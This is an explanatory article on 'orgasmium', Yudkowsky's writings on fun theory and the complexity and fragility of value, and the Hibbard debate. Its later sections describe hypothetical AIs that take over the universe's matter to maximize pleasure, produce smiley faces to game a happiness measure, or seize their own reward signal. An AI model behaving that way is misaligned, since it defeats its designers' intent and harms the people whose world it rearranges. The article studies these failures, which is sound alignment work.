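# Orgasmium in Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on fun and the complexity of value

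## What orgasmium means and where the word appears

Orgasmium is hypothetical matter that constantly feels as much pleasure as matter can feel and does nothing else. It has no plans, memories or curiosity, and nobody knows how to make it. The name joins "orgasm" to the ending of element names such as sodium. People use the word to ask whether turning the whole reachable universe into orgasmium would be the best possible future or a disaster, given that no other arrangement would contain as much pleasure.

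The example became popular on LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of the blog posts of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on artificial intelligence. In posts from 2007 to 2009, Yudkowsky argued that people want many things besides happiness, and orgasmium became the standard example of a future full of happiness but without the other things people want. Several of those posts do not contain the word, though, and some of the ideas people now associate with it came from his readers.

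The LessWrong wiki defines orgasmium as "a homogeneous substance with limited consciousness" in a constant state of supreme bliss. "Homogeneous" means that every part is the same, and "constant" means that its state never changes. The consciousness is essential, because a substance that behaved like a happy brain but felt nothing would be worthless even to someone who cares only about pleasure.

### The ideas behind the example

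Hedonistic utilitarians have the clearest reason to want orgasmium. They hold that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total of pleasure minus pain. On this view nothing else counts, and a second pleasure exactly like the first adds just as much value. If some arrangement of matter yields more pleasure per unit of resources than any other, let p be that yield and R the stock of usable matter and energy. Using all of R for the best arrangement gives a total of p × R. Setting some of R aside for forests or libraries gives a lower total, unless they produce pleasure at the same rate. This calculation leaves out complications such as any pain that the conversion causes. But the reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Usually that is the claim that only pleasure counts, though one could also deny that identical pleasures add up.

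A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake, not as a means to something else. Money is not a terminal value for most people, since they want it for what it buys. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom*, one of the posts that use the word orgasmium, gives an evolutionary account of how a means can become an end. Evolution produced creatures that enjoy sex because sex spread genes, but people who use birth control still enjoy it even though it spreads no genes. People who disagree about orgasmium mainly disagree about whether humans have one terminal value, pleasure, or many.

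Orgasmium is easily confused with two older thought experiments. One is wireheading, which means getting pleasure or reward by stimulating its mechanism directly, without the events that normally cause it. The word comes from the image of a wire run into the brain's pleasure centre. LessWrong's wiki page *Fun Theory* uses "wirehead" for people who stimulate the relevant parts of their brains and feel bliss for eternity while pursuing no other experience. A wirehead still has a whole human brain, most of which isn't needed for the bliss, and orgasmium is what would be left if somebody removed the unneeded parts.

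The philosopher Robert Nozick described the experience machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). It gives users any experience they like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while their bodies float in a tank and none of it happens. Nozick expected most people to refuse because they want to do things, not merely feel as if they did. That reason applies to orgasmium too, but orgasmium is much poorer than life in the machine because it lacks even the illusion of a novel or a friend. So a person could willingly plug into Nozick's machine and still object to becoming orgasmium.

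Tiling means filling all reachable space with copies of one small pattern, the one that scores highest on some goal. Yudkowsky used the image well before he wrote about orgasmium. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) pictured an AI tiling the solar system with smiley faces or reward counters. He returned to the image in *Magical Categories*, which discusses a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to build machines that learn to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language and find it rewarding. Yudkowsky worried that such machines might tile the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. A better-known example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Hardly anyone would defend a universe full of smiley faces or paperclips, which feel nothing, but some people do defend one full of orgasmium.

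### The texts from 2002 to 2009

Yudkowsky wrote about the problem years before he used the word "orgasmium". His web page *Singularity Fun Theory*, posted on 25 January 2002, opens with a list of worries about very long lives in a technologically unlimited future. The worries include whether eternal life will be boring, whether people will have to alter themselves until they enjoy carving table legs for a thousand years, and whether "blissing out" one's pleasure centre is the highest form of existence.

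He answered that worry indirectly, by trying to describe one kind of fun that never runs out and does not consist in blissing out. His candidate was emotional involvement in an ever-growing supply of new and complicated problems. He also ranked some ways of enjoying food after the body is gone. He called eating a million bags of virtual potato chips without gaining weight "very philosophically unenlightened". He thought "the least enlightened course of all" was to switch on the sense of good taste without a meal, or to skip taste and switch on the pleasure centre itself. This is wireheading, and the subject is still a person who uses a switch, not someone who has been turned into a substance.

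*Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, from November 2007, begins with a conversation between Yudkowsky and the futurist Greg Stock. Stock had predicted that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real thing. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible and said he would make sure never to take them. The post is central to his case against a future of pure pleasure, but it does not use the word orgasmium. Its example is a drug for a scientist who would otherwise continue to work in science.

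Yudkowsky was using the word by the following summer. On 30 August 2008, according to LessWrong's later rerun notice, *[SEQ RERUN] Qualitative Strategies of Friendliness*, he published a post about AI designers who hope to get a good outcome by describing it to the AI in everyday terms like "happiness". ("Friendliness" was his name for an AI's having goals that are good for humanity.) He asked there whether it would be the greatest fulfilment of humanity's potential if everyone ended up with a brain "hotwired to experience maximum happiness forever", or "perhaps just replaced with orgasmium gloop".

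The wording distinguishes wireheading, in which the brains survive with new wiring, from orgasmium, in which they are gone. The sentence doesn't mention AI, but the post is about what a powerful AI might do if told to make people happy. So Yudkowsky himself made the connection between orgasmium and AI before his readers stated it more bluntly.

Yudkowsky did not define orgasmium in that sentence. Perhaps the word was already in use, or perhaps he thought its meaning was obvious. Who coined the word is unknown.

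Most of the remaining texts belong to Fun Theory, Yudkowsky's name for the study of what would make a very long and technologically unlimited life worth living. He wrote the series in December 2008 and January 2009, and the 2002 page now directs visitors to it. According to the dates on LessWrong, *Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun* appeared on 17 December, *The Uses of Fun (Theory)* on 2 January, and an overview of the series on 25 January.

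*Complex Novelty*, published on 20 December 2008, comes nearest to describing orgasmium without naming it. Yudkowsky quoted a passage from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* about Peer, a character who lives as software and whose program gives him a new all-absorbing hobby at random intervals. Peer has just made table leg number 162,329 and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching two hundred thousand. Yudkowsky found this horrifying. He wrote that someone who would alter himself to love table legs might as well lie on a pillow as "a limbless eyeless blob having fantastic orgasms".

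The blob is an individual on a pillow, so it falls a little short of orgasmium, but readers made the connection at once. One commenter complained, "You keep mentioning 'orgasmium' like it's supposed to horrify me," and said that it did not. Another, who thought Yudkowsky was too strict about what counts as worthwhile fun, told him that orgasmium was not the only alternative to purism. The post does not contain the word, so the first commenter must have met it elsewhere in Yudkowsky's writing, possibly in the August post. The phrase "keep mentioning" suggests that there were other places too.

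Yudkowsky used the word in *In Praise of Boredom*, a post about the human dislike of repetition published on 18 January 2009. In it, he imagined meeting aliens who do not share that dislike. Each of them might spend its life on the most exciting level of the most exciting video game their species had ever found. Or, if they had no fear of a monotonous existence, they might "just collapse themselves into orgasmium," an idea he did not discuss further in the post.

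The aliens do this to themselves because nothing in their values holds them back. In a separate passage of the same post, *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky used a paperclip maximizer to show that a mind can search for better methods without ever feeling bored. The post contains both the word "orgasmium" and a single-minded AI, but not the story of an AI that fills the universe with pleasure.

*Value is Fragile* followed eleven days later, on 29 January 2009. Its thesis is that leaving out even one part of human values can make a future nearly worthless. This rests on the complexity of value, the thesis that what humans care about cannot be compressed into one or a few simple rules. Orgasmium illustrates both theses well, but the word does not appear in the edited text of the post.

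### From orgasmium to hedonium

A contributor with the username PeerInfinity created a wiki entry called "Orgasmium", which existed by January 2011. Its early wording, preserved in the revision history on LessWrong, was that an AI programmed to "maximize happiness" may simply tile the universe with orgasmium. The entry then noted that some people who believe this consider it a good thing and others do not, so people can agree about what the AI would do while disagreeing about whether the result is bad. According to the entry, those who do not consider it good use orgasmium to argue that terminal values do not all reduce to happiness.

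The AI version of the idea also appeared without the word "orgasmium". Another wiki entry, LessWrong's *Complexity of value*, repeated the blob image from *Complex Novelty* in a warning that a badly constructed artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI with abilities as broad as a human's, might turn us into "blobs of perpetual orgasm".

A wiki editor once redirected the orgasmium entry to "Utilitronium", as if the two words were synonyms. A reader objected on the discussion page that utilitronium is matter optimized for the maximum utility of its creator and need not be sentient, while orgasmium is matter optimized to experience maximum utility itself. By this definition, a paperclip maximizer's utilitronium would be paperclips.

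Vladimir Nesov, a regular contributor to the site, replied on 19 January 2011 that the redirect had been a minimum-effort improvement on what came before, and that the entry was now better than that. He also said the reader should have written "bliss" or "happiness" instead of "utility", because utility is not necessarily something anyone experiences. In decision theory, utility measures how well an outcome satisfies an agent's preferences, and an agent can score very highly while feeling nothing, or without ever learning that it has. The reader's distinction is valid with that correction, and the current entry keeps a version of it by describing hedonium as "the hedonistic utilitarian's version of utilitronium".

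"Hedonium" is a newer name for orgasmium. Editors of the LessWrong wiki first added it as an alternative and later swapped the two, so the entry is now titled "Hedonium" and gives orgasmium as the other name. The new word probably came from outside the site. *Hedonium*, an entry on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, credits the word to Carl Shulman, who used it in his essay *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* of 24 March 2012. If this credit is right, LessWrong's definition cannot have included the words "also known as hedonium" before that spring.

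The same editors define hedonium as an arrangement of the universe's resources optimized for producing pleasurable experience. They say some writers use utilitronium as a synonym for hedonium, while others use it for whatever state a utilitarian regards as the ultimate bearer of value. For a preference utilitarian, that would be satisfied preferences, not pleasure. This second use is narrower than the meaning given in the objection on LessWrong's discussion page, where utilitronium's creator could be any agent with any goal. Paperclips would count as utilitronium under that meaning, but no utilitarian regards them as the ultimate bearer of value.

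Hedonium is now the more common word, and it has the advantage of naming pleasure in general rather than one kind, but the idea has changed little. The EA Forum post *illusionists should try to build hedonium* describes it as a mind "pared down to the bare essentials required for having happy experiences", made with as few resources as possible. Contributors to LessWrong other than Yudkowsky were using the word orgasmium two years before Shulman's essay. In January 2010, Wei Dai opened the argument of *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* with an alien who has all the values of a typical human being, plus a wish to fill the universe with orgasmium.

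People have not always been sure how much the word covers. In a LessWrong exchange, *natural wireheadings formal request*, one reader suspected another of applying "orgasmium" to a being that has varied, complex and intense fun and really does things, instead of just feeling as if it did. The other reader denied it. The wiki's definition excludes such a being, which is neither homogeneous nor in a constant state and is much closer to what Yudkowsky recommended in Fun Theory.

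## Yudkowsky's case against a future of pure pleasure

Yudkowsky built his case between November 2007 and January 2009. He began with one person's reasons for turning down extra happiness and ended by claiming that a future missing a single important value could be worth almost nothing. A reader can accept those reasons without accepting the final claim, and rejecting orgasmium requires much less than the whole case.

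### Refusing the pill

In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky recounts telling Greg Stock that he wouldn't take pills that simulated the joy of scientific discovery. Stock replied that the pills would be so much more fun than scientific work that the real thing couldn't compete. Yudkowsky granted that this was possible and still refused. Since he and Stock didn't disagree about how happy the pills would make him, his refusal would make no sense if happiness were all he wanted.

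Yudkowsky disputed the view that all human desires are ultimately desires for happiness, whether one's own or other people's. A reader pointed out that philosophers already mostly argue against this view. But it has an obvious appeal, because people tend to do what makes them happy.

Yudkowsky replied that a result of an action need not be the only reason for it. If he takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing a blog post, he wants the pain to stop for its own sake, but he may also want to get on with the post. To reduce all value to happiness, one would have to show that happiness is the only result that counts. It would not be enough to show that happiness follows from most choices, or even that it is the most important result of every choice. Yudkowsky credited the point to a paper by Sober and Wilson, though he couldn't remember which one.

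This refutes a bad inference, but it doesn't show that anyone actually has a reason other than happiness. The pill example, which keeps the happiness but removes the discovery, is meant to show that some people do.

Yudkowsky also argued that if happiness were the only reason for acting, it would be hard to explain how people could care about one another except as sources of a warm glow. This argument works against someone who thinks people want only their own happiness, but not against a hedonistic utilitarian, who already counts everyone's happiness and is the most likely person to want orgasmium.

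One commenter argued that if Yudkowsky values discovery, valuing it must make him happy, so happiness is still the final reason. But if "happiness" covers whatever a person ends up choosing, then refusing the pill is also a pursuit of happiness, and happiness in this sense is no longer a reason to prefer orgasmium to scientific work.

Yudkowsky still thought that value depends partly on someone's experience. He imagined a screensaver producing beautiful pictures in a closed room where no one ever sees them, and said he wouldn't value it. His moral intuition, he wrote, seems to require "both the objective and subjective component to grant full value". On this view, a scientific discovery has full value only if it is real and someone takes joy in it.

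He applied the same test to love. It would disturb him if people retreated into holodecks, the simulated environments of *Star Trek*, and fell in love with "mindless wallpaper", even if they never found out. He wouldn't enter one himself, even if he could take a pill to forget he had done so. He also cared whether people reached happiness by their own efforts or because somebody was secretly steering them. He concluded that he had many terminal values, among them art, love, freedom and friendship, and that becoming "a pleasure center in a vat" would waste humanity's potential.

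Yudkowsky's wording makes clear that his claim about two components is an intuition, and he offers no argument to a reader who doesn't share it. Orgasmium has the experience without the object, so on this view it falls short of full value, but Yudkowsky doesn't say in the 2007 post how far short. Someone could agree with the whole post and still think that a universe of orgasmium would be fairly good.

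### Goals that are good to pursue

The pill example shows what Yudkowsky would refuse, and Fun Theory was his attempt to describe what he would want instead. He discussed the role of effort in *High Challenge*, a post of 19 December 2008. It starts from the prophecy that machines will one day do all the work while people play computer games. But games contain difficult tasks, so people will want programs that help them play, and it would be simpler still to make the games easy from the start. This reasoning ends with a person staring forever at a screen that reads "YOU WIN".

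From this he concluded that people should choose long-run goals that are "good to pursue and not just good to satisfy". Curing cancer is a different kind of goal, because its value lies in ending the disease. He would buy a cure from aliens for thirty dollars even if that spoiled twenty years of absorbing research. But a civilization can't rely on such goals indefinitely, because each one ends when it is achieved. His later summary, *31 Laws of Fun*, turns this into advice for people imagining utopias, who should clear away low-quality drudgery to make room for better challenges rather than try to abolish work.

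This criticism only partly applies to orgasmium, because endless bliss is also an ongoing process. Yudkowsky recognized this difficulty and asked why the process had to involve doing things, when it could consist of passive experience, "like the Buddhist Heaven".

Yudkowsky wasn't sure how anyone would build a mind that only experiences. Even the idle thoughts of someone lying in bed come from parts of the brain that evolved to solve problems. He asked how much of the brain outside the pleasure centres one could remove without losing the experience of pleasure. Whether orgasmium is possible depends on the answer, which he declined to give. He appealed instead to his own preference: "A happy blob is not what, being human, I wish to become."

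Yudkowsky based this objection on not wanting to become more passive, and wrote that the fact that natural selection built humans to do things justifies nothing. Fun Theory also appeals to what people want, since Yudkowsky asked readers what, on reflection, they would want for themselves and others. Nothing in *High Challenge* shows that a reader who would like to be a happy blob is mistaken.

### Whether the challenges would run out

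If people ran out of challenges, bliss might be the best thing left, and the future would resemble the life of Peer, the Greg Egan character who alters his own mind to enjoy carving table legs. In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky tried to show that the challenges wouldn't run out.

But learning uses up fun. The first Rubik's Cube a person solves can teach general ideas, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest alone. The second teaches less, and a larger cube adds little. Smarter people learn faster, so they should run out of fun sooner. By that reasoning, Peer's best plan would be to make himself so stupid that every table leg was a new challenge.

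Yudkowsky argued that a chimpanzee can't enjoy the ideas in a Rubik's Cube. Fun problems lie between the trivial and the impossible, and he bet that a growing mind gains more of them than it loses as old ones become too easy. The number of problems a mind of size N can represent grows like 2^N. Only some of those are fun, but he thought that even if the number of fun ones grew only as N², a deliberately low guess that he did not derive, there would be more than a mind of fixed size could bear to work through. Doubling N from 10 to 20 multiplies N² by four and 2^N by about a thousand.

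Yudkowsky also saw the Busy Beaver problem in mathematics as a hint that deep insights never run out, though he called the hint suggestive but not conclusive. The problem is to find the longest time that a Turing machine (a very simple abstract computer) with a given number of internal states can run before it stops. No single program can solve this for every number of states.

One commenter couldn't see why solving the nth irrelevant mathematical problem was any better than carving the nth table leg. The objection seems partly right, since an endless supply of new problems doesn't make them worth solving. Yudkowsky conceded that a reader might not want to spend eternity studying slightly larger Turing machines, but said that novelty was only one of the things missing from Peer's life. Another reader pointed out that Peer hadn't exhausted anything, because his software picks his hobbies at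 random. The passage Yudkowsky quoted supports that reading, so Peer is a better example of pleasure detached from any purpose than of a mind that has run out of things to do.

The argument therefore removes one reason for choosing bliss, namely that nothing else would be left. It gives someone who would choose bliss anyway no reason to reconsider.

### Boredom as a terminal value

A large supply of novelty also does not guarantee that anyone will want it. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* puts boredom, along with sympathy and consciousness, at the top of a short list of human qualities. He said that losing any one of them would lose most of the future's expected value.

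Yudkowsky first had to define boredom, since people don't mind some kinds of repetition. Nobody wants to get bored with breathing or with thinking. He proposed that people should seek novelty at a level between these two, in activities that could teach them something new. Replaying one level of *Super Mario Brothers* forever is boring in this sense, and changing the colour of the pixels slightly each time doesn't help.

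One could argue that every intelligent agent should get bored sometimes. Any agent has to divide its effort between looking for better methods (exploring) and using the best method it has found so far (exploiting), and an agent that never explored would do badly.

Yudkowsky answered by considering a paperclip maximizer, which would put some resources into searching for better ways to make paperclips and use the best known method for everything else. As the search turned up less and less, the maximizer would devote less to thinking and more to making paperclips, until it was doing the same thing nearly all the time. Humans want a steady stream of novelty, even though it is not the most efficient way to explore, because evolution made them enjoy exploration for its own sake.

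A mind that wants only pleasure has a reason to look for better pleasures until further search isn't worth the effort. After that, it has no reason to do anything except repeat the best one it has found. This step in Yudkowsky's case depends less on the reader's tastes than any other, and it explains how a mind could arrive at orgasmium without being stupid.

A reader later objected on LessWrong that efficient optimizers do show boredom while most of their options remain unexplored, and that boredom is missing from the paperclip example only because the search is over. This is a fair correction to the idea that only humans get bored, but it doesn't help much with orgasmium, because the mind makes orgasmium after the search is over.

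The economist Robin Hanson, who wrote alongside Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, doubted that this account of boredom described humans in general. He asked whether it was the human concept of boring or "the Eliezer concept". Plenty of people seem happy to keep winning in the same way for years. Hanson thought that people want a new car or a promotion for the status it signals, not because they expect to learn anything from it. If he is right, much of the human taste for novelty is a means to something else and not a terminal value.

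One reader asked whether such people eat the same food every day or see the same film each time they go to the cinema. They don't play the same level of the same game every time they sit down, even if their lives look repetitive from a distance. Another reader sided with Hanson, observing that some people happily play *Mario Kart* thousands of times. Hanson's objection weakens the claim that people want novelty because it teaches them something. It gives less support to orgasmium, because someone who enjoys the thousandth race may still not want one unchanging moment forever, and a desire for status is not a desire for pleasure alone.

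### Three minds with something missing

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky claimed that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail. He said he would welcome a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures he couldn't understand, but he expected the future to be dull if this inheritance failed. To show how small a loss could cause this, he described minds that have nearly all human values but lack one.

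Yudkowsky describes a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, so it spends the rest of time replaying "a single highly optimized experience". This comes closest to orgasmium, which is also repetitive. But because the mind keeps its other values, the experience could be as rich as the best day of a long friendship. Orgasmium contains only bliss, so reaching it would require removing far more than boredom.

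Yudkowsky then imagined a mind that wants the feelings people most enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. He called it "its own experience machine". It differs from orgasmium because its inner life is varied and seems to be about something. The complaint that its feelings don't correspond to anything also applies to orgasmium, whose bliss isn't about anything.

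The mind without subjective experience is nearly the opposite of orgasmium, because it makes real discoveries but can't enjoy them. Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't know whether such a mind was possible. A hedonist would agree that a future with only such minds has no value, so this example should get the widest agreement, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to reject orgasmium.

He didn't defend these verdicts at length. He wrote that a proper defence would mean going back through 75% of his posts on *Overcoming Bias*, and that he would assume readers knew them. Much of that background supports the factual claim that human values don't appear in every intelligent mind. A mind without boredom wouldn't acquire it by getting smarter. Nor would it decide that its goals were "wrong" and rewrite them, because it would have no other standard to judge them by. A reader can accept all of that and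 still ask whether the repeated experience is worthless. Yudkowsky relied on readers recoiling from the description, as he did, to settle that question.

### Complexity and fragility

The argument uses two theses that people often confuse. The complexity thesis is that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, which means that even the shortest computer program that specifies them exactly is long. The fragility thesis is that a small mistake in such a specification can lead to an outcome far from what we value. The LessWrong wiki compares this to dialling a friend's telephone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend.

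The comparison is a good one partly because it shows that something as short and simple as a telephone number can be fragile. A large photograph, by contrast, takes millions of numbers to describe but is still recognizable with thousands of wrong pixels. So the complexity of human values doesn't by itself make them fragile.

Katja Grace, who researches the risks of AI, made a related objection in *But exactly how complex and fragile*. She argued that the standard examples of value's fragility leave a value out entirely rather than getting it slightly wrong. Someone describing a face from scratch may forget to mention nostrils. A machine-learning system trained on many faces will also represent them imperfectly, but it will usually draw something very much like a face. Grace's objection weakens the claim that small errors are fatal, but it doesn't make orgasmium look any better, because orgasmium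 is not a slightly inaccurate version of human life.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill suggest treating the value of the future as the product of many factors. Suppose there are ten, each scored from 0 to 1. If all ten score 0.9, the product is about 0.35. If nine score 1 and the last scores 0, the average is still 0.9 but the product is 0. Yudkowsky's three minds fit the second pattern. On this model, orgasmium has no value even with a perfect score for pleasure, because it scores 0 on at least one other factor.

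If values instead add up, orgasmium is worth something, possibly a great deal. If each new unit of it adds as much as the last, while the value of art and friendship levels off, enough orgasmium could outweigh everything it replaced. So having many terminal values isn't enough to rule out orgasmium. Yudkowsky also needs something like his 2007 claim that experience and its object have their full value only together, which he based on intuition.

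Forecasts also depend on whether losing one valuable property is enough to make the future nearly worthless. *Varieties of Doom*, a LessWrong post from November 2025, lists six properties that would make AI successors valuable, including consciousness, boredom and a tendency to avoid wireheading. It multiplies the estimated probabilities of each and gets about a 46% chance that the successors have all six. For the classic paperclip outcome, in which nothing of value survives, it multiplies the chances of losing each property and gets about 4 in 10 million. Commenters objected that, on Yudkowsky's view, losing any one property is enough, so the same estimates give a 54% chance of a nearly worthless future. These calculations assume that the properties are independent, which another commenter questioned.

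*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) uses a number β to measure how badly a description misrepresents human values, where β = 0 means a perfect match. One of its theorems suggests that a description with any nontrivial error will leave at least one catastrophic set of values unexcluded, though this does not show that most slightly wrong values are catastrophic. Another finds that more error is tolerable when humans regard more states of the world as perfect. The fragility of human values would then depend on how choosy humans are, and people differ on that.

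### Fragility between people

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes up those differences in the essay *An even deeper atheism*. He takes Yudkowsky's general lesson to be that extreme optimization for slightly wrong values tends to produce a worthless result. The reasoning is roughly that two sets of values may agree about ordinary situations but disagree about the far less ordinary ones that a powerful optimizer also searches. If they do disagree there, a future that scores perfectly on one set is no better than a random arrangement of matter by the standards of the other.

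This reasoning applies to people as well as AI. Carlsmith points out that some people, including several of his friends, would be content with endless repetition or with life in an experience machine. If acting on their values would destroy everything Yudkowsky cares about, they are in effect paperclip maximizers from his point of view. Even hedonists might settle on slightly different ideas of the best pleasure, which Carlsmith calls hedonium-1 and hedonium-2, and each group would see the other's universe as wasted.

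Carlsmith says nobody has yet defended the convenient empirical hypothesis that people would come to agree if they thought long enough, so that his friends would end up caring about novelty and contact with reality. Without it, Yudkowsky could say that fragility is milder between humans, but he would need to explain why, and the explanation might also soften his verdict on some of the other futures he fears. Otherwise, he has to accept that many humans, given unlimited power, would make a future he considers worthless.

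Carlsmith himself doesn't accept the bleak conclusion. He thinks a great many people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips, and he suspects the problem comes largely from imagining a single agent with power over everything. People with different values have managed to live together partly because none of them has ever had that much power.

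## How an AI told to maximize happiness could produce orgasmium

In the usual story of how orgasmium might come about, somebody builds an AI whose only goal is to maximize happiness, and it becomes able to rearrange matter on a very large scale. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, compare such an AI to a genie that has enormous power and takes every instruction literally. They expect that such an AI, if told to maximize pleasure, would fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each in an endless loop of the most pleasurable experience possible.

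### Why the AI would drop everything else

An AI told to maximize happiness scores each possible future by the total pleasure in it. Music, friendship and knowledge add to the score only through the pleasure they cause. A LessWrong page on the complexity of value, last edited by Yudkowsky and others in 2016, explains why this goal can be harmful even though these things do cause pleasure in everyday life. An AI that can change the world only slightly might give people more freedom, because that can make them a little happier. A much more powerful AI would compare freedom with every other way of producing happiness, and a large number of brains set to maximum happiness would score higher.

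Since matter and energy are limited, the AI would favour whatever yields the most pleasure per unit of resources, however little each mind feels. The table compares three ways to use a million units of resources, with invented numbers.

| Arrangement | Resources for each | Pleasure from each | Pleasure per unit | Total pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy human life | 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 500,000 |
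| Human with pleasure centre held on | 80 | 800 | 10 | 10,000,000 |
| Minimal pleasure circuit | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 100,000,000 |

The circuit feels only a fiftieth as much pleasure as the happy human, but it needs only a ten-thousandth of the resources. If each circuit adds 1 unit of pleasure to the total, keeping one such human adds 50 units but uses the resources of 10,000 circuits, which would have added 10,000. Even someone twenty times as happy would add only 1,000 units with the same resources.

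In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky gives a general reason why the highest-scoring arrangement would look so strange. He credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the observation that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the features the goal leaves out to extreme values. If the goal counts pleasure but ignores the size of the mind that feels it, the AI has a reason to make minds as small as it can. A thorough search tends to end at such extremes, so the strange result doesn't depend on the AI misreading a vague instruction.

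Limiting how much pleasure the AI is told to produce doesn't obviously help. Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose task is to put four buckets of water in a cauldron, and which gets no credit for adding more. It can still raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron in case something goes wrong. An AI with a fixed quota of pleasure might keep building pleasure circuits for the same reason. If the designers forbid one extreme solution, Yudkowsky expects the AI will usually find another that the rules allow.

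The bottom row of the table depends on how small a mind can be and still feel pleasure, which nobody knows. If pleasure requires a whole brain, or if the goal counts only human pleasure, humans with their pleasure centres held on satisfy the goal best. If the AI maximizes average pleasure instead of the total, it has no reason to make a huge number of minds, but it could raise the average by getting rid of the less happy ones. Muehlhauser and Helm say that nobody can predict exactly what a pleasure-maximizing machine would do.

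### Errors of measurement and errors in the goal

People often confuse orgasmium with other ways a plan to maximize happiness could go wrong. If the designers want people to be happy but measure happiness by smiles, an AI could score very highly by filling space with tiny smiley faces, even though nobody would feel anything. This is an error of measurement, because smiles can exist without happiness. Tiny smiley faces already exist. Scientific American's *When Art and Science Meet, Nanoscale Smiley Faces Abound* describes some that a researcher folded out of DNA, each about 100 nanometres across, so that 50 billion fit in a drop of water.

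An AI could also keep humans alive with their pleasure centres constantly active. Muehlhauser and Helm start from research suggesting that pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations. An AI could add as much gloss as possible to everything people feel, or rebuild their brains so that lying motionless on the ground feels wonderful. These people would really feel pleasure, so if pleasure is what the designers wanted, the AI would have measured it correctly, and any objection would have to be to the goal. If the designers wanted people to have satisfying lives and used pleasure-centre activity as a gauge, they would also have made a measurement error.

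An AI that makes orgasmium produces exactly the pleasure its goal specifies, with no measurement error. Anyone who calls the result a failure has to say what the goal left out.

But something that feels nothing could easily be mistaken for orgasmium. Designers might define pleasure as a reward signal, the number that measures how well a learning program is doing. Muehlhauser and Helm point out that an AI could then build trillions of tiny minds, each maximizing its own reward signal. If these programs feel nothing, the designers have made the same kind of error as in the smiley-face example.

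An AI might instead wirehead itself by taking control of its own reward signal. Its designers intended the signal to rise when people became happier, but the AI sets it directly to its maximum. Nobody else becomes happier, and unless the AI can feel, the result contains no pleasure. This is another error of measurement, but here the AI tampers with the measuring device instead of feeding it misleading input. Muehlhauser and Helm set this case aside because they doubted that an agent wanting only reward could become superintelligent. They thought it would not model itself, and so could not protect or improve its own hardware.

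Better measurement would prevent the smiley faces, but it would make orgasmium more likely. An AI that could detect pleasure perfectly would ignore anything that only looked happy and would maximize actual pleasure.

In an example on the LessWrong page, somebody tries to teach an AI what "worthwhile happiness" is. The AI first suggests a universe of tiny learning programs receiving high rewards. Then, as the teacher corrects it, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and later a human in a holodeck. When the teacher explains that relationships should be real, the AI asks what makes a relationship good. The tiny programs may feel nothing, so rejecting them may only correct how the AI measures happiness. But the wired brain is already as happy as it can be, so rejecting it changes the AI's goal to something other than maximum happiness.

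### The dispute with Bill Hibbard

Yudkowsky used the smiley-face example to respond to a proposal in Hibbard's *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). Hibbard argued against controlling AI with fixed laws, because laws are ambiguous and a super-intelligent machine could look for loopholes. He wanted machines to love people instead. Simple machines would learn to recognize expressions of happiness, and engineers would then hard-wire what they learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values. The more intelligent machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness. Hibbard warned against reducing their values to a single number such as average happiness, since that might reward a machine for causing the deaths of unhappy people.

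By May 2003 Yudkowsky was arguing on a mailing list that "euphoride", apparently an imaginary drug, would meet the goal of Hibbard's machine, and so would quintillions of tiny mannequins. He argued that the machine would seem to work properly until it was powerful enough to replace people. In the email *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) replied that an intelligent mind doesn't just chase an immediate stimulus, but builds a model of the world in which happiness goes with family, freedom, friends and meaningful work. He wrote that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but had never been tempted to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

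The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter in which he quoted the 2001 proposal and asked whether the galaxy would "end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the assumptions contradictory, because the AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley from a human face.

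In the email thread *Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) agreed that a superintelligence could tell human smiles from molecular smileys, but said that this wasn't the issue. An AI only has to notice a difference to tell two pictures apart, but it needs a rule for what counts as a smile to classify them. Suppose it has learned from pictures of human smiles, dogs, cats and boats. A rule that accepts human smiles and rejects molecular smileys would fit every picture it has seen, but so would a rule that accepts both. A cleverer AI will not automatically choose the rule its designers had in mind.

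*Magical Categories* illustrates this with a story that Yudkowsky admits may not be true. In the story, the US Army trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, but all the photos with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all the photos without them on sunny days, so the network learned to recognize the weather. In another email of the 2006 thread, Yudkowsky argued that a network the size of a galaxy would have done the same.

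Hibbard had a better answer than the charge of contradiction. He argued that people broadly agree about what counts as a human being, and that an AI rewarded for agreeing with people will learn to classify things as they do. In his opening email, he had already pointed to a revised design from 2004, in which the AI keeps learning from people what happiness is instead of relying on values fixed in advance. Yudkowsky replied that this moves the problem, because the AI now needs a rule for what counts as agreement, and tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" might satisfy that rule.

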